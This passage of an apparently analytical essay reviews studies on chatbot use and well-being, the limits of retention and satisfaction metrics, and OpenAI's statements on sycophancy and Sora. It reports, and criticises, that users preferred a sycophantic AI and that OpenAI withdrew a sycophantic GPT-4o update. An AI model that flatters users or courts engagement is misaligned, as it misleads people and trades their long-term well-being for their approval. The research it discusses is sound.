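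Asking people only about the chatbot would not detect this effect. They would probably prefer the sycophantic version, as another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggests. In that experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without labels, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

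### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length with a commercial product. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

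The people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse results on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people whose month was going badly may also have turned to the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for later events, such as a break-up in week two. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being, through less contact with people.

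In the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, people averaged 4.4 minutes a day with the text chatbot, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Some of this difference may be because listening takes longer than reading. A product team that judged the chatbots by minutes of use would still have chosen the expressive voice, although it had no detectable effect on how lonely people were.

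On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the decrease may have been due to the season.

### Expecting too little from an AI companion

First-session ratings overstated the lasting appeal of warmth, but people who haven't yet tried an AI companion may expect too little of it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had a group of 54 people predict how they would feel after 15 minutes with a chatbot companion. Their predictions averaged 43.6 on a 100-point scale, where lower numbers mean less lonely and more connected, but their ratings afterwards averaged 34.5.

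They may have underestimated how pleasant it is to be occupied. People who spent the 15 minutes watching YouTube made nearly as large an error (45.1 against 36.8). Those who talked to another person predicted their feelings more accurately.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 314 people talk to a companion every day for a week, while 246 others predicted how each day would go. Each conversation reduced loneliness by 5.9 points on average, compared with a predicted 4.4. This is only weak evidence that people underestimate the benefit. The difference was not significant on any single day, and it was significant over the week only in a test that treated each person's seven ratings as coming from seven different people. It was not significant in an analysis that accounted for the repeated ratings.

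The relief itself was more reliable. It was greatest on the first day and stayed about the same for the other six. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a month of conversations had no effect on well-being. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately after each conversation, and a chat can cheer someone up for an hour every evening without making her less lonely by the end of the month.

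### A month without Facebook

Long experience of a product doesn't tell people what life would be like without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of leaving Facebook by having randomly selected users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being.

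Allcott and colleagues also measured how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook. People who had just spent four weeks without it asked for less money than people who had kept using it, and they also used it less after the experiment. The researchers conclude that the usual methods may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users.

Four weeks off Facebook may have changed people's habits as well as their knowledge of the two options, so their later valuation was not necessarily more accurate, even though they had tried both. Someone who has lost the habit of checking Facebook needs less money to stay off it, even if she has learned nothing about how much she enjoys it. The rise in well-being suggests that people did learn something, but they also knew less about the news, a loss that a question about mood would not measure.

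Kirk and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had used only one version of the AI, and nobody asked them to rate it again after a month away.

### When to ask and what to ask about

Developers can misjudge how people feel about an assistant after a month if they ask only the users who remain. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant, and 600 of them rate it at 80 and 400 at 30, for an average of 60. Within a month, 300 of the dissatisfied people leave. The average among the remaining 700 is 73, which is 13 points higher even though nobody has changed their mind. Developers should therefore follow up with everyone who started, including those who left. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided the problem by paying participants to continue.

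A rating given after a month is of little use for judging any one answer, but it can reflect a chatbot's manner, which is part of every session. A developer can randomly give users different versions and compare their ratings at the first session and the twentieth, as Kirk and colleagues did with about 400 people per version. If early ratings always exaggerated the appeal of warmth by a similar amount, the developer could correct them without waiting for later ratings each time. One trial with one model isn't enough to establish such a correction, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that it would differ from one trait to another.

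The choice of question matters at least as much as the timing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a developer who asked which version was more engaging would have chosen a warm one, but less confidently each week. Asking about helpfulness would have given no reason to prefer either version, while measuring how sorry people were to stop would have strengthened the case for the warm one over the month. Helpfulness seems the best of the three measures for an assistant meant to get things done, but it can mislead on its own, since METR's programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Enjoyment is a large part of a companion's purpose, so it would be odd to ignore it when judging one.

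Another problem with asking people whether they want to continue using a product is that using it can create the desire for it. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the sadder participants were to stop, the more they expected to seek AI companionship in future. This is one reason Kirk and Summerfield, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, want AI to balance people's immediate well-being with their long-term autonomy.

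*Retention*, the share of users who come back, is even less suitable as a measure of satisfaction. People return because a product is useful, but also because they are bored or haven't solved their problem. If one assistant explains a tenancy agreement in one visit and another takes three, the worse assistant will have higher retention. The cocaine users kept returning to a button they called worthless. Low retention is more informative, since people rarely abandon something they both enjoy and need, but they may also leave because they got what they came for.

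### What companies say they measure

After withdrawing a sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would change how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) described an effort to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term, not only whether people liked an answer at the time. OpenAI said it cared less about clicks and time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

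The same statement says that OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Retention alone can't support that inference. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, which are easier to measure than whether those users are better off. None of these statements gives a figure for long-term satisfaction or explains how OpenAI calculates it.

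In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a more specific test for Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used it. If they didn't, Altman said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the app.

In March 2026, six months after the launch, OpenAI did announce that it was closing Sora, but for other reasons. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and the need to focus. New downloads had also been falling, by 32% from November to December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the closure as part of an effort to simplify the company's products. Neither report mentions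 a survey of whether users felt better off.

Such a survey would have been a clear improvement on counting clicks, but respondents would have had to imagine how the past six months would have gone without Sora. It would also have missed most of those who had already deleted the app, unless OpenAI had found and contacted them. Paying a random selection of users to give up Sora for a month, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook, would have answered the question more directly.
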